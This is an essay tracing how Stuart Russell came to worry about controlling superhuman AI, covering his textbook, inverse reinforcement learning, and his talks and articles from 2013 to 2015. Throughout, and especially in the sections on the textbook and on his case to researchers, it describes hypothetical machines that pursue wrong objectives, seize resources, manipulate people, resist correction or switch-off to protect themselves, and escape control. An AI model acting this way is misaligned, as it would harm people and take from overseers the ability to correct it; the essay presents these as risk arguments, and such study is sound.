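# Stuart Russell's turn to the control of superhuman AI and his advocacy among AI researchers

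## Russell's place in AI research and what his textbook said before 2013

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI since its first edition in 1995. Around 2013 he came to believe that his field might be heading towards a disaster, and he has since spent much of his time trying to persuade other AI researchers of this. He worries about superintelligent AI, meaning a machine that makes better decisions than people in nearly all domains. The control problem is how people could keep power over such a machine. Failure to solve it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

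Many people had said similar things before Russell, but few of them had written the textbook that AI researchers learned from, so what he taught before he changed his mind is worth examining.

### From physics to rational agents

As a schoolboy in 1975, Russell wrote his first chess program, which ran on a supercomputer at Imperial College London. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, he recalls that the program was a stack of punched cards two feet high and did not play very well. He still planned to become a physicist, and he earned a first-class degree in physics at Oxford in 1982.

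In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview with the online magazine Edge, Russell explains why he turned away from physics. A lecturer he admired was translating the 81 grand unified theories then current into mathematical logic to see which ones differed. After translating 64, the lecturer had found only three distinct theories. Two had no observable consequences, and the third would take about 10³¹ years to test. Russell went to Stanford to study computer science instead. He finished his doctorate there in 1986 under Michael Genesereth, a logic-minded AI researcher, and joined the Berkeley faculty the same year. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for AI researchers under 35.

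The work he was proudest of from those years concerned limited rationality. Economists call an agent rational if it picks the action with the highest expected utility, that is, the best average score over everything that might happen. Russell liked this as a definition of intelligence but saw that no real machine could meet it. Nobody can compute the perfect move even in chess, which is fully visible and far simpler than the real world. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and one of them does best on average in the environments where the machine has to work. Russell called that program "bounded optimal" and proposed it as the proper target for AI.

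A related idea, rational metareasoning, is that a system should choose which computations are worth doing. A chess player, for example, does not waste time working out how to exploit a silly reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. Russell's method estimates how much each possible computation would improve the final decision and carries out the most valuable one first. He showed that this method could control the search in game-playing programs with very good results.

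He also changed his mind about probability. The Stanford group built expert systems, programs that chained together if-then rules taken from human specialists, and its members had told him that probability was no use for this. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a web of conditional probabilities, convinced him that they were wrong. He gives the example of meningitis, which causes a stiff neck at a fairly stable rate. The chance that a patient with a stiff neck has meningitis, however, depends on whether there is an epidemic or the patient has just been in a car crash, so rules that infer the disease from the symptom fail when circumstances change.

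By then the expert-systems industry was collapsing and damaging AI's reputation. Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990. At a dinner with Wall Street people in 1993, he found that they considered AI a dead subject, rather like cold fusion. He feared the field would fail, and he thought its textbooks were part of the problem because they had separate chapters on language, search and games, with nothing to connect them. He had about 200 pages of lecture notes. Norvig, then at Sun Microsystems, had the programming skill and easy temper needed for a joint book.

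### The textbook and the standard model

Russell and Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence*, admit in the preface to the second edition that the "Modern Approach" of their subtitle is a "rather empty" phrase. The content behind it was a single organising idea: AI is the design of rational agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It has an objective, which is whatever its designers built it to achieve, often written as a utility function that gives every outcome a score. (In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, the score arrives step by step and goes by the name of reward.) For each available action *a*, given its evidence *e*, the agent works out

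EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible resulting states *s*, P is the probability of each state and U is its score. It then takes the action with the highest total. Search, planning and game playing become special cases of this one calculation under different assumptions about the world, such as whether the agent can see everything or whether it has an opponent.

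The scheme tied AI to economics, statistics and operations research, and Russell thinks it helped the field mature. Much of the textbook is about how a machine can estimate P well, but the scheme assumed that U would be supplied from outside, complete and correct. Hardly anyone noticed this assumption. Russell's research on limited rationality made it too, asking what a machine should do when it cannot think for long enough, but taking for granted that it had been given the right objective.

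Much later, Russell called this way of working the standard model. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines it as the design of systems that optimise "a fixed, known objective". Other fields work this way too. Control engineers minimise a cost function and statisticians a loss function, and in both cases a person writes the function down beforehand.

Suppose a passenger tells a driverless taxi to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and the car takes that as its entire objective. A human driver would understand that the passenger also wants to arrive alive. The car's objective has no term for safety, so the car will give up any amount of safety to save one second. A better engine and a better route planner make this worse, because they give the car more ways to save time by taking risks. The car lacks value alignment, which is agreement between the objective a machine pursues and what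 people actually want.

After watching Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to beat Samuel, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 paper that people who put a purpose into a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire. Russell now finds that paper inspiring, but he did not build the textbook around it.

In a 2013 post, *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reported that 1,200 universities used the textbook and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. The number of universities later passed 1,300, in 118 countries. These figures are better evidence of how many students learned about the rational agent than of how many read the passages on risk, which come at the end of a very long book.

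### Two accounts of success

Russell and Norvig closed the first edition with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" The question came from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young academic confuses a panel of eminent literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell realised that AI researchers had no better answer when asked what would follow if their own work succeeded.

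Russell describes the section as raising the possibility of good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. The slides for his later talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* reproduce two passages that appear to come from it. One retells the Lodge scene, followed by the question of why anyone should worry, since intelligent computers are plainly more useful than unintelligent ones. The other mentions a suggestion by the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec that the human race may find its own survival less important once it has created higher intelligences. That passage ends with "Something to think about, anyway," which is hard to read as a warning.

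Russell's explanation is that in 1994 he could see there was an issue but had no good understanding of why designers would lose control of what they make. A gorilla might wonder whether its ancestors were wise to produce humans, but the comparison doesn't explain why designers would lose control, because gorillas did not design humans.

The third edition, published in December 2009 with a 2010 date, was much more definite. Its section on the ethics and risks of AI lists six dangers. Five get a paragraph or two each: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of human uniqueness, undesirable uses, and a loss of accountability. The sixth has the heading "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race" and runs to three and a half pages. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes the textbook's line that with this technology "the wrong hands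 might belong to the technology itself". Still, the discussion of this sixth danger takes up only about 0.3 per cent of the book's 1,152 pages.

Russell and Norvig ask there whether AI is riskier than ordinary software. They consider three possible sources of risk, each corresponding to a part of the rational agent.

The machine may be wrong about the state of the world. A missile-defence system might mistakenly detect an attack and launch a counterattack that kills billions. This risk is hardly new, since a human officer could misread the same radar screen.

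The utility function may be wrong. The textbook's example is a machine whose objective is to minimise human suffering, added up over time. Humans will find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the machine's best policy is to kill everyone as soon as possible, since there is no human suffering without humans. The machine would reach this policy by correctly following its objective, without any malfunction.

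Or the machine's learning may turn it into something its designers never intended. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI, and they give it most of the space. For the argument they turn largely to other people. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a superior successor, and so on in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave humans far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided, Good added, that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The proviso tends to fall off when people repeat the line. It is missing from Russell's own later slides.)

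Russell and Norvig next discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the institute that became MIRI, who held that designers should build in friendliness to humans from the start but expect their own designs to be flawed. They add that a machine's utility function cannot be static, because circumstances and moral views change. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to restore slavery. But they consider a machine that can revise its values no safer. It might notice that humans think it acceptable to kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill humans because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

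Finally, the textbook cites Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Minsky had once suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might seize all of Earth's resources to make more powerful computers for the job. Gaining computing power and staying switched on are both instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for almost any objective.

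Russell and Norvig conclude from these cases that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards. That conclusion seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Minsky's program still pursues exactly the objective its makers gave it, which specified the theorem but left out preserving the Earth. The example belongs with the suffering-minimiser, as a case of the wrong utility function. Russell's later case would rest on the combination of a badly chosen objective and a machine good at achieving it, both of which the third edition had already discussed under separate headings.

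Russell had also written almost all of those pages as a survey of other people's views. He says that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were mostly outsiders to mainstream AI research. That description fits Yudkowsky but not Minsky, although Minsky's remark was made in passing and led to no programme of work. MIRI was delighted with the "mainstream academic exposure". Students could learn from the textbook that some people held these views, but it was much less clear what Russell and Norvig themselves thought anyone should do, beyond adding safeguards.

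### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Russell had already worked, for other reasons, on a method that bears directly on the wrong-objective problem. In a short 1998 paper, "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments", he asked whether reinforcement learning was a good model of how animals and people learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds the behaviour that maximises it. A scientist testing the theory on a living creature has to work in the other direction, because only the behaviour is visible. Russell called this inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what an agent wants from how it behaves. He noted that econometricians had been estimating something similar under another name.

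Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked out the first algorithms with him, and they published "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" in 2000. Suppose an observer knows how the world responds to each action and sees that the agent always takes a certain action in each state. Let R be a list of the rewards for being in each state, and let V be the list of long-run values that follow from R if the agent carries on as observed. The behaviour is optimal for R exactly when, in every state, the observed action leads on average to successor states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In symbols, with P₁ for the transition probabilities under the observed actions, Pₐ for those under an alternative and γ for the discount on future rewards,

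P₁V ≥ PₐV for every alternative *a*, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

If R is zero everywhere, then V is too and the inequality holds, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing. Many other reward functions also satisfy the condition, so behaviour alone does not determine what an agent wants. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one that makes the observed action better than the next-best action by as much as possible, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve easily. The method recovered rewards close to the true ones on small test problems, including a five-by-five grid and a toy car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

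They gave two motives, one scientific and one practical, and neither was safety. Biologists who modelled foraging bees had assumed that a bee's reward was a simple function of nectar, but a bee might weigh nectar against distance, wind and predators. An engineer who wants a machine to drive well can rarely write down what good driving consists of, and it may be easier to extract the objective from a good driver. This resembles the airport taxi example, but the engineer's concern is that a bad objective gives a bad product. The method also stays within the standard model, because the machine optimises the extracted reward function in the usual way. In 2000 inverse reinforcement learning was a contribution to machine learning, and Russell's other interests in the following decade included monitoring patients in intensive care. By the mid-2010s he was listing inverse reinforcement learning in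 his slides as a route to value alignment.

### The profession's view in 2009

The field officially examined the question once in this period. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. Russell knew Horvitz's work well. As a graduate student at Stanford, Horvitz had helped bring probability into medical expert systems. The panel's members, about two dozen established researchers, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to restrict their experiments with recombinant DNA.

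The meeting led to no restrictions. The panel's interim report, issued that August, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The members did think more research was worthwhile on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid surprises. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion before anyone argued about its likelihood. Much of the remaining discussion concerned nearer-term issues, such as legal liability and criminal uses of AI.

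The panel treated the fear of losing control chiefly as one held by lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists. It suggested that AI scientists reach out to the public and explain why they themselves felt comfortable. Its report shows what respectable opinion was like a few months before the third edition appeared with its three and a half pages. The evidence is limited, because the panel was a hand-picked group that reached its conclusions in a weekend, and the report is too short to show how.

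## How his view changed, 2012 to spring 2014

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had become convinced that superhuman AI was a matter for the mainstream of his field, and possibly the most important question facing humanity. He does not say there what convinced him. Journalists who interviewed him later have tended to attribute the change to a flash of insight on the Paris Metro, but that account fits badly with what he was already telling audiences in 2013, so documents from the time are a better place to start.

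### From Paris to Beijing

In 2012 Russell won a Blaise Pascal Chair, which the French state and the Paris region created in 1996 to attract eminent foreign scientists. Each chair covers 12 months of research, which the holder can spread over two years, according to *Big Data Initiative leader Russell wins Blaise Pascal Research Chair*, an announcement from CITRIS, the University of California institute where he was leading work on big data. Russell seems to have done so, since the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS* says he held the chair from 2012 to 2014.

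There is no sign that he went to Paris to work on the control problem. For a guest lecture in Grenoble in January 2013, he chose a much older interest of his, how to combine logic with probability. In the abstract of *Unifying logic and probability* (Russell, 2013), he mentions that a *New Scientist* cover article had greeted such work as a "New Dawn for AI", and he promises to explain the technical ideas behind it. He does not mention risk, though an abstract is weak evidence of what worried him privately.

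On August 9, 2013, Russell chaired a panel he had organized in Beijing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the main international meeting of AI researchers, with funding from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He called it "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?", almost word for word the heading he and Norvig had used in 1995. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford group that studied existential risk, announced that the panel would discuss how to balance AI's risks and benefits, and what the field should do now to forestall future risks.

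One of the four speakers, Anders Sandberg, came from that institute and studied human extinction professionally. Russell had him speak at the AI profession's own conference alongside Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester, who had just finished a term as president of AAAI, the society that had convened the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009. The other two speakers were Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who had helped write principles of robotics for a British research council, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car.

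In the surviving slides for *The Future of AI*, Russell begins by asking why people do AI. He answers that researchers want to create intelligent systems, assume that more intelligence is better, and believe they can succeed because only ingenuity and physics limit them. He adds that progress is accelerating, that an industrial and military race is under way, and that the field may soon have a roadmap. He then quotes I. J. Good's line about the last invention, without its proviso, and states that success would be "the biggest event in human history". On the next slide he repeats this statement and adds "and perhaps the last event in human history". He ends with questions, including whether anyone can affect the future of AI and whether the solutions are technical or social.

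The written record from August 2013 shows that Russell had decided the question was enormous, but the slides don't explain why success might be the last event. No slide mentions objectives, though he and Norvig had discussed badly chosen utility functions in their 2010 textbook. He had at most ten minutes and may have said more aloud.

Bryson (2013) wrote up the session a few weeks later in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. The panellists had wondered whether anyone would come, since it was a Friday afternoon, no more papers followed, and the delegates could go sightseeing in Beijing. But the hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary lectures. Bryson remembers the roughly 45 minutes of discussion after the talks as "intense but cordial". She took the turnout as proof that AI researchers care about the topic. They may well have cared, but the turnout doesn't show how many agreed with the speakers,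 and some of the audience may have come only to see the man who built the driverless car.

The panel argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Bryson pointed out that whole cultures, languages and species have been wiped out. One of the optimists, whom she declines to name, replied that this had only happened to some group of people, never to everyone. Bryson answered that "groups are getting bigger."

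Someone in the audience then asked what the panellists recommended. Bryson recalls that Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard and organise themselves, as the scientists working on biological weapons had done under President Nixon, who renounced such weapons in 1969, and to do better than the physicists had. The comparison shows that he hoped to persuade the researchers themselves, before the dangerous technology existed. It is much less clear what he wanted them to give up, because biologists could renounce a class of weapon and carry on with biology, but Russell feared the success of AI's main project.

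Bryson made a more specific recommendation, that designers not build machines that care about social status, so that no robot would suffer from being a subordinate or wish to be a superior. This would address machines that seek to dominate people, but not Minsky's theorem-proving program, which has no interest in status. She thought Thrun may just have wanted people not to be afraid.

She would have called the whole subject AI ethics, but Russell resisted the label. She does not give his reason.

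### The talk at Dulwich

In November 2013 Russell spoke at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an old art museum in south London. Most of his listeners were retired people with a general interest in ideas and no scientific training, so he had to leave out everything technical. Russell remembers this as the first time he tried out his ideas in public. He had already presented them in Beijing three months earlier, but perhaps he does not count an audience of AI researchers as the public.

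After explaining what AI was, he nominated five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

- Everyone dies, in an asteroid impact, a climate catastrophe, a pandemic or something similar.
- Everyone lives forever, because medicine defeats ageing.
- People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
- A superior alien civilisation visits the Earth.
- People invent superintelligent AI.

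He argued that superintelligent AI would win because it covered much of the rest of the list. Far better decision-making would help people avoid the physical catastrophes that might kill them all, and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. Russell thought that the arrival of superintelligent AI would resemble that of a superior alien civilisation in many ways and was much more likely. People also have some say over AI, which they would not have over aliens.

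Then he asked the audience to imagine that such a civilisation had told humanity it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He said the result would be worse than pandemonium, yet people expected superintelligent AI to arrive and their response so far had been underwhelming. (For a later talk he turned this into an exchange of emails, in which the aliens warn the United Nations and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.) He closed with the line from Beijing about the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

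Russell's case for paying attention to superintelligent AI is hard to fault if the listener grants that such AI is possible, but his case for fearing it is incomplete. Every reason he gave for ranking AI above the other candidates was a benefit, and he raised the danger only when he mentioned aliens and in his closing line. Aliens would have formed their purposes without considering us, whereas a machine gets its objective from the people who build it. Anyone who trusts those people to choose a good objective can accept Russell's whole ranking without worrying. He needed to argue that people are bad at specifying objectives, but that argument does not appear in his summary of the talk.

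The comparison also assumes an arrival date. A message from space would establish both that the visitors existed and when they would land, but AI researchers disagreed about whether superintelligent AI would come at all. The thirty to fifty years was not a firm forecast by Russell, either. In 2020 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, that he expected seriously risky AI towards the end of the century, which was later than most AI researchers expected it. This time he used an asteroid as the comparison, saying that if astronomers found one that was likely to hit the Earth in sixty or seventy years, it would be quite reasonable to worry now. He conceded that it is much easier to see what would go wrong with an asteroid.

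Russell wrote his account of the Dulwich talk about six years later, but documents from just before and just after the talk support the main parts. The talk's closing line is on the Beijing slides, and the reference to aliens appeared in print the following April.

### The article with Stephen Hawking

In April 2014, Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*, a film about superintelligent AI. He had read the reviews but had not seen the film, because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. He was due to stop in Boston on the way home for a Defense Department meeting, so he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing it. From the second row, he watched anti-AI activists gun down a Berkeley professor of AI, played by Johnny Depp, and found himself shrinking down in his seat.

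On 19 April 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article about the film *Transcendence* in the Huffington Post. The British newspaper the Independent also carried it. The article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, uses the film mainly to introduce its subject. They write that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and potentially the worst in history.

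They point to self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri, and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as early products of an arms race in information technology. The benefits could be huge, and might include an end to war, disease and poverty. But they also see risks. Armies were already considering weapons that choose and attack their own targets. After that, AI might transform the economy and bring both great wealth and great dislocation. In the long run, no physical law prevents people from building machines that compute better than the human brain, and such machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had suggested. They might outwit financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The article argues that the impact of AI depends on who controls it in the short term and on whether it can be controlled at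 all in the long term.

The article then turns to the aliens, with a slightly different joke in which humanity answers their message by telling them to call when they get here and promising to leave the lights on. It uses the joke to attack the idea that the experts must already be dealing with the problem. It says that very little serious research was going on outside four non-profit institutes: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. For Russell this was an accusation against his own colleagues, none of whose university departments were on the list. The article ends by asking everyone to consider what they could do, but it contains no research proposal. Like the Dulwich talk, it doesn't explain why machines built by people would act against them, though it says the machines might escape control.

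The Independent's headline presented the article as Stephen Hawking's, with "a group of leading scientists" in the line below. Hawking's name must have brought in readers whom Russell could not have reached alone, but it also meant that the public saw the argument as a warning from a famous physicist. Three of the four authors were physicists, and an AI researcher could dismiss them as knowing nothing about AI. It was harder to dismiss Russell that way, since the researcher had probably learned the subject from his textbook. It is hard to establish how many researchers reacted in either way. The only effect Russell reports is that the article publicly committed him to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

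### The Paris Metro

During the same stay in Paris, Russell joined a choir as a tenor. He told a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that he is not a very good musician and always had to learn his part on the Metro on the way to rehearsal. One day in 2014 he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, a choral setting of the composer's *Adagio for Strings*, and was struck by its beauty. It occurred to him that what matters, and so what AI is for, is "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". This raised the question of how machines, if they have a duty to improve human experience, would know what it was.

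Russell gave much the same account to the Daily Telegraph, where de Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?* quotes him as realising that "AI doesn't know what the quality of human experience is". He found this an interesting new way of thinking about AI and, in his words, tucked it away.

His thought on the train was about what AI should be for and what machines would have to find out to serve that purpose, not about AI being dangerous. Someone who expected AI to stay harmless forever could have had the same thought, and might have concluded only that better products need better information about their users.

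A few months later, the idea became part of an answer to the control problem. At a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, Russell talked about inverse reinforcement learning with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had imagined a superintelligent machine turning the world into a paper-clip factory. "That was where the two things came together," he told Quanta Magazine. A machine that did not know what people wanted could try to infer it from their behavior, using the method Russell had proposed in 1998 for quite different reasons.

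The accounts disagree about the date. *AI and Uncertainty*, an article in *Skeptic* magazine, places the episode on a winter evening in 2014. De Quetteville puts it "nearly 10 years" before his interview, which cannot be right. He refers to General Sir Nick Carter as the serving head of the British armed forces, and Carter left that post in 2021, so the interview took place by then. Ten years earlier, Russell had not yet received his Paris chair. Even if "nearly" means nine, the episode would fall at the very start of Russell's time in Paris.

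A date early in 2014 fits best. Russell was still living in Paris that April. The Quanta article places the episode some months after a neural network startled researchers by teaching itself to play Atari video games, a result first published in December 2013 by DeepMind, the London company that built the network. That would put the journey after both the Beijing panel and the Dulwich talk. *Human Compatible* also supports this order, though only by omission. Its opening pages, where Russell recounts how he came to worry about AI, go from Dulwich to *Transcendence* without mentioning the Metro.

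Russell has also credited the episode with more over time. By his account in the 2020 Quanta interview, he made the link between not knowing what people want and inverse reinforcement learning during his later conversation with Bostrom. In 2022 he told *Skeptic* that a key part of his Paris epiphany was realising that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. People often tidy up their memories of having a good idea, so the 2020 version, with its two separate steps, is probably closer to what happened.

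### What changed his mind

Russell has never fully explained why his view changed. Some of the possible causes other than the Metro episode are based on his own words, and others on what people have inferred from the timing.

Russell gives most prominence to the question from David Lodge's novel, which he had a personal reason to notice. His parents had sold their house in Birmingham to Lodge, and Russell had just arrived in Berkeley when he read about Lodge's fictional academics, who travel between thinly disguised versions of the two places. The scene evidently stayed with him, since he used the question as a heading in 1995 and again as the title of the Beijing panel. But he had been asking it since the 1980s, so it cannot explain why he answered it differently in 2013.

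Faster progress in AI is a better explanation for the timing. From about 2011, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, produced dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and translation. In *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, the radio host Kurt Andersen introduces Russell as someone who began ringing alarm bells as AI's feats accelerated. The Beijing slides give this description some support, because Russell listed accelerating progress among the reasons for believing that AI could succeed. His argument required only that success had become plausible, not that it was close, and as late as 2020 he told Carroll that at least half a dozen major breakthroughs were still needed. A researcher who remembered the field's low standing in the early 1990s had good reason to notice the change. The Atari result, though, came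 too late to have prompted the panel.

Outsiders probably influenced Russell too. He had read Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Good by the time of the 2010 textbook, and he invited Sandberg to Beijing. He also writes that the issue "belonged in the mainstream", which implies that it had been outside it. But he does not say in the book that any of these outsiders persuaded him. The clearest debt he acknowledges is to the conversation with Bostrom, which was about the remedy.

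The evidence that time away from Berkeley helped change his view is weaker. Russell does not make the connection himself, and his Grenoble lecture shows that he spent at least part of that time on familiar technical problems. Still, the dates match, and a year free of teaching and committees could have given him time to consider larger questions.

Human-rights campaigners also influenced Russell. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, he became a vocal advocate of a ban on lethal autonomous weapons after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013. The email gave him a reason that year to think that AI researchers might have to restrain themselves, which may be why he compared them with the scientists who had worked on biological weapons. It does not explain his worry at Dulwich about AI getting out of control, because a weapon that kills the people its owner wants dead is not out of control in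 that sense.

Accelerating progress seems the most likely of these to have finally convinced him, adding to a question he already had and arguments others had already made. This is an inference, since Russell himself says only that he was convinced by 2013.

### Whether it was a conversion

Popular accounts describe either a sharp change or almost none. According to TIME, Russell spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of superhuman AI, then became preoccupied with what would happen if AI succeeded. According to Air Mail's August 2026 article *The View from Here*, he had been saying since the 1990s that AI was both an opportunity and a threat and that a fairly simple change of approach would reduce the danger, but "no one much listened."

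TIME leaves out how long he had been asking the question. Air Mail dates his conclusions to the 1990s, before he had reached them. The 1995 textbook took no firm position, and Russell did not begin to work out his change of approach until 2014, so his colleagues could hardly have ignored such a proposal in the 1990s.

In 2013 Russell stated in his own voice, in front of his peers, a fear that he had earlier reported as other people's near the end of a textbook. He had called the issue something to think about, and now he called it possibly the most important question there is. This was a large step for a scientist of his standing, but it built on his earlier views. It was not a "conversion" from one belief to its opposite, because he had never taught that superhuman AI would be safe. De Quetteville reports that the discovery was no great shock to Russell, because he had read a lot of science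 fiction as a child.

The word fits rather better for what began in 2014. The idea that machines should not know their objective in advance contradicts the standard model, on which Russell had based his research and textbook for decades. His Beijing slides had listed "the more intelligent, the better" among the field's reasons for doing AI. By the time of *Human Compatible*, he was calling that slogan a mistake because of what AI researchers had taken intelligence to mean.

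Russell never turned against AI research itself. He told de Quetteville that people sometimes approach him as if he were about to press the nuclear button and tell him to take his hands off the keyboard, but he thinks the problem needs more research.

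## The case he put to AI researchers, late 2014 to 2017

Russell explained why machines that people build might act against them in a short essay in November 2014 and at greater length in a talk the following January. His Dulwich talk and his article with Hawking had not included this explanation. Many in the audience in January built AI systems for a living, and Russell argued in the vocabulary of his own textbook.

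### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell wrote the essay in answer to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who considered the fear of AI a kind of religion. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that people had taken useful techniques, such as face recognition and machine translation, and attached them to a story about a superior being that would soon run the world. He imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that kill people, and thought it made little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out. He wanted society to worry about the "actuator", the device that does the physical harm, and thought talk of AI distracted people from it. The piece appeared in the online magazine Edge, whose editor invited other thinkers to comment.

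Russell called his comment "Of Myths and Moonshine". He agreed that nobody had proved AI would end the world, but he did not think proof was necessary. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a news item from the Cambridge existential-risk centre he advised, quotes him as asking only for a convincing argument that points to "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Almost any disaster has a more-than-infinitesimal chance, so whether a risk meets his standard depends on how convincing the argument is.

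Russell's argument had nothing to do with machines becoming conscious. As AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* records, he was concerned about machines that make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means the expected utility of the outcome and a human designer has presumably specified the utility function. He saw two problems:

1. The utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are very difficult to pin down.
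2. Any sufficiently capable machine will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it succeed in its assigned task.

Russell had now combined two ideas that the 2010 textbook had kept separate, that a machine may have the wrong objective and that it may protect itself. A machine with only the wrong objective is a bad product that its owner can switch off and correct, and self-protection alone is tolerable as long as the machine does what people want. A machine with both traits pursues the wrong thing and has a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

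Little of this was original. Russell credited Omohundro with the more substantial arguments, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, said that Russell had described its position. Russell's contribution was to present the danger as a consequence of the field's own definition of a good machine. Anyone who had learned from his textbook that an intelligent agent maximises expected utility could follow the argument without first accepting any claims about robot uprisings.

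In another short essay for Edge, he argued that a machine can be better at making decisions without making better decisions, a distinction he thought his colleagues were overlooking. When a machine does something stupid because of a bad utility function, AI researchers tend to say the decisions were great and the utility function wasn't the system's fault. Russell asked why it wasn't, since nobody would accept that excuse from him. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is likely to happen.

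### The talk in Puerto Rico

Russell gave the fuller version in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 3 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists him as one of four speakers in the opening session, with a talk titled "The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence". The other three reviewed AI and the law, AI and economics, and how and when researchers might create human-level AI.

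The audience was fairly technical and very senior. The scientific organising committee included Russell and Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, the president of IJCAI, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and Elon Musk also came. Yudkowsky, whom the 2009 panel would have counted among the outsiders, sat on a panel about the intelligence explosion with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the guest list shows which prominent researchers were willing to discuss the subject, but not what the profession thought of it.

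Russell reused several slides from Beijing but changed the tone slightly. He had called success perhaps the last event in human history, and now wrote that "it's important that it not be the last".

As in Beijing, Russell started from the field's own aim of creating ever more intelligent systems. Industry had the same aim and a great deal of money. He pointed out that once speech recognition or an automated vehicle is good enough to use, small improvements are worth billions. His argument required only that the field succeed, not that anyone behave badly or carelessly.

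Russell also rejected several popular beliefs. He said that machines do not have an IQ that rises with the speed of computer chips, because they develop a few narrow abilities first and general intelligence later. He added that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent. He argued that machines could affect humanity with only an Internet connection and no armies of robots, since "humans do it with words". This also answers Lanier, whose example was a drone, a single actuator that society could ban. A machine that can write messages and move money can get people to act for it. Finally, Russell's argument assumed only that the machine makes decisions competently, not that it is malevolent.

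His own concern about better AI was that it may be "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". (The slide has asterisks after "we" and "really", presumably because people disagree and are often unsure what they want.) His examples were instructions to calculate pi, make paper clips or cure cancer. He compared them with the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that.

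### Why a small error in the objective matters

In the Edge essay, Russell gave a mathematical answer to the objection that engineers often get objectives slightly wrong without catastrophe. He considered a machine that controls *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them. Such a machine, as AI Impacts quotes him, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible for them.

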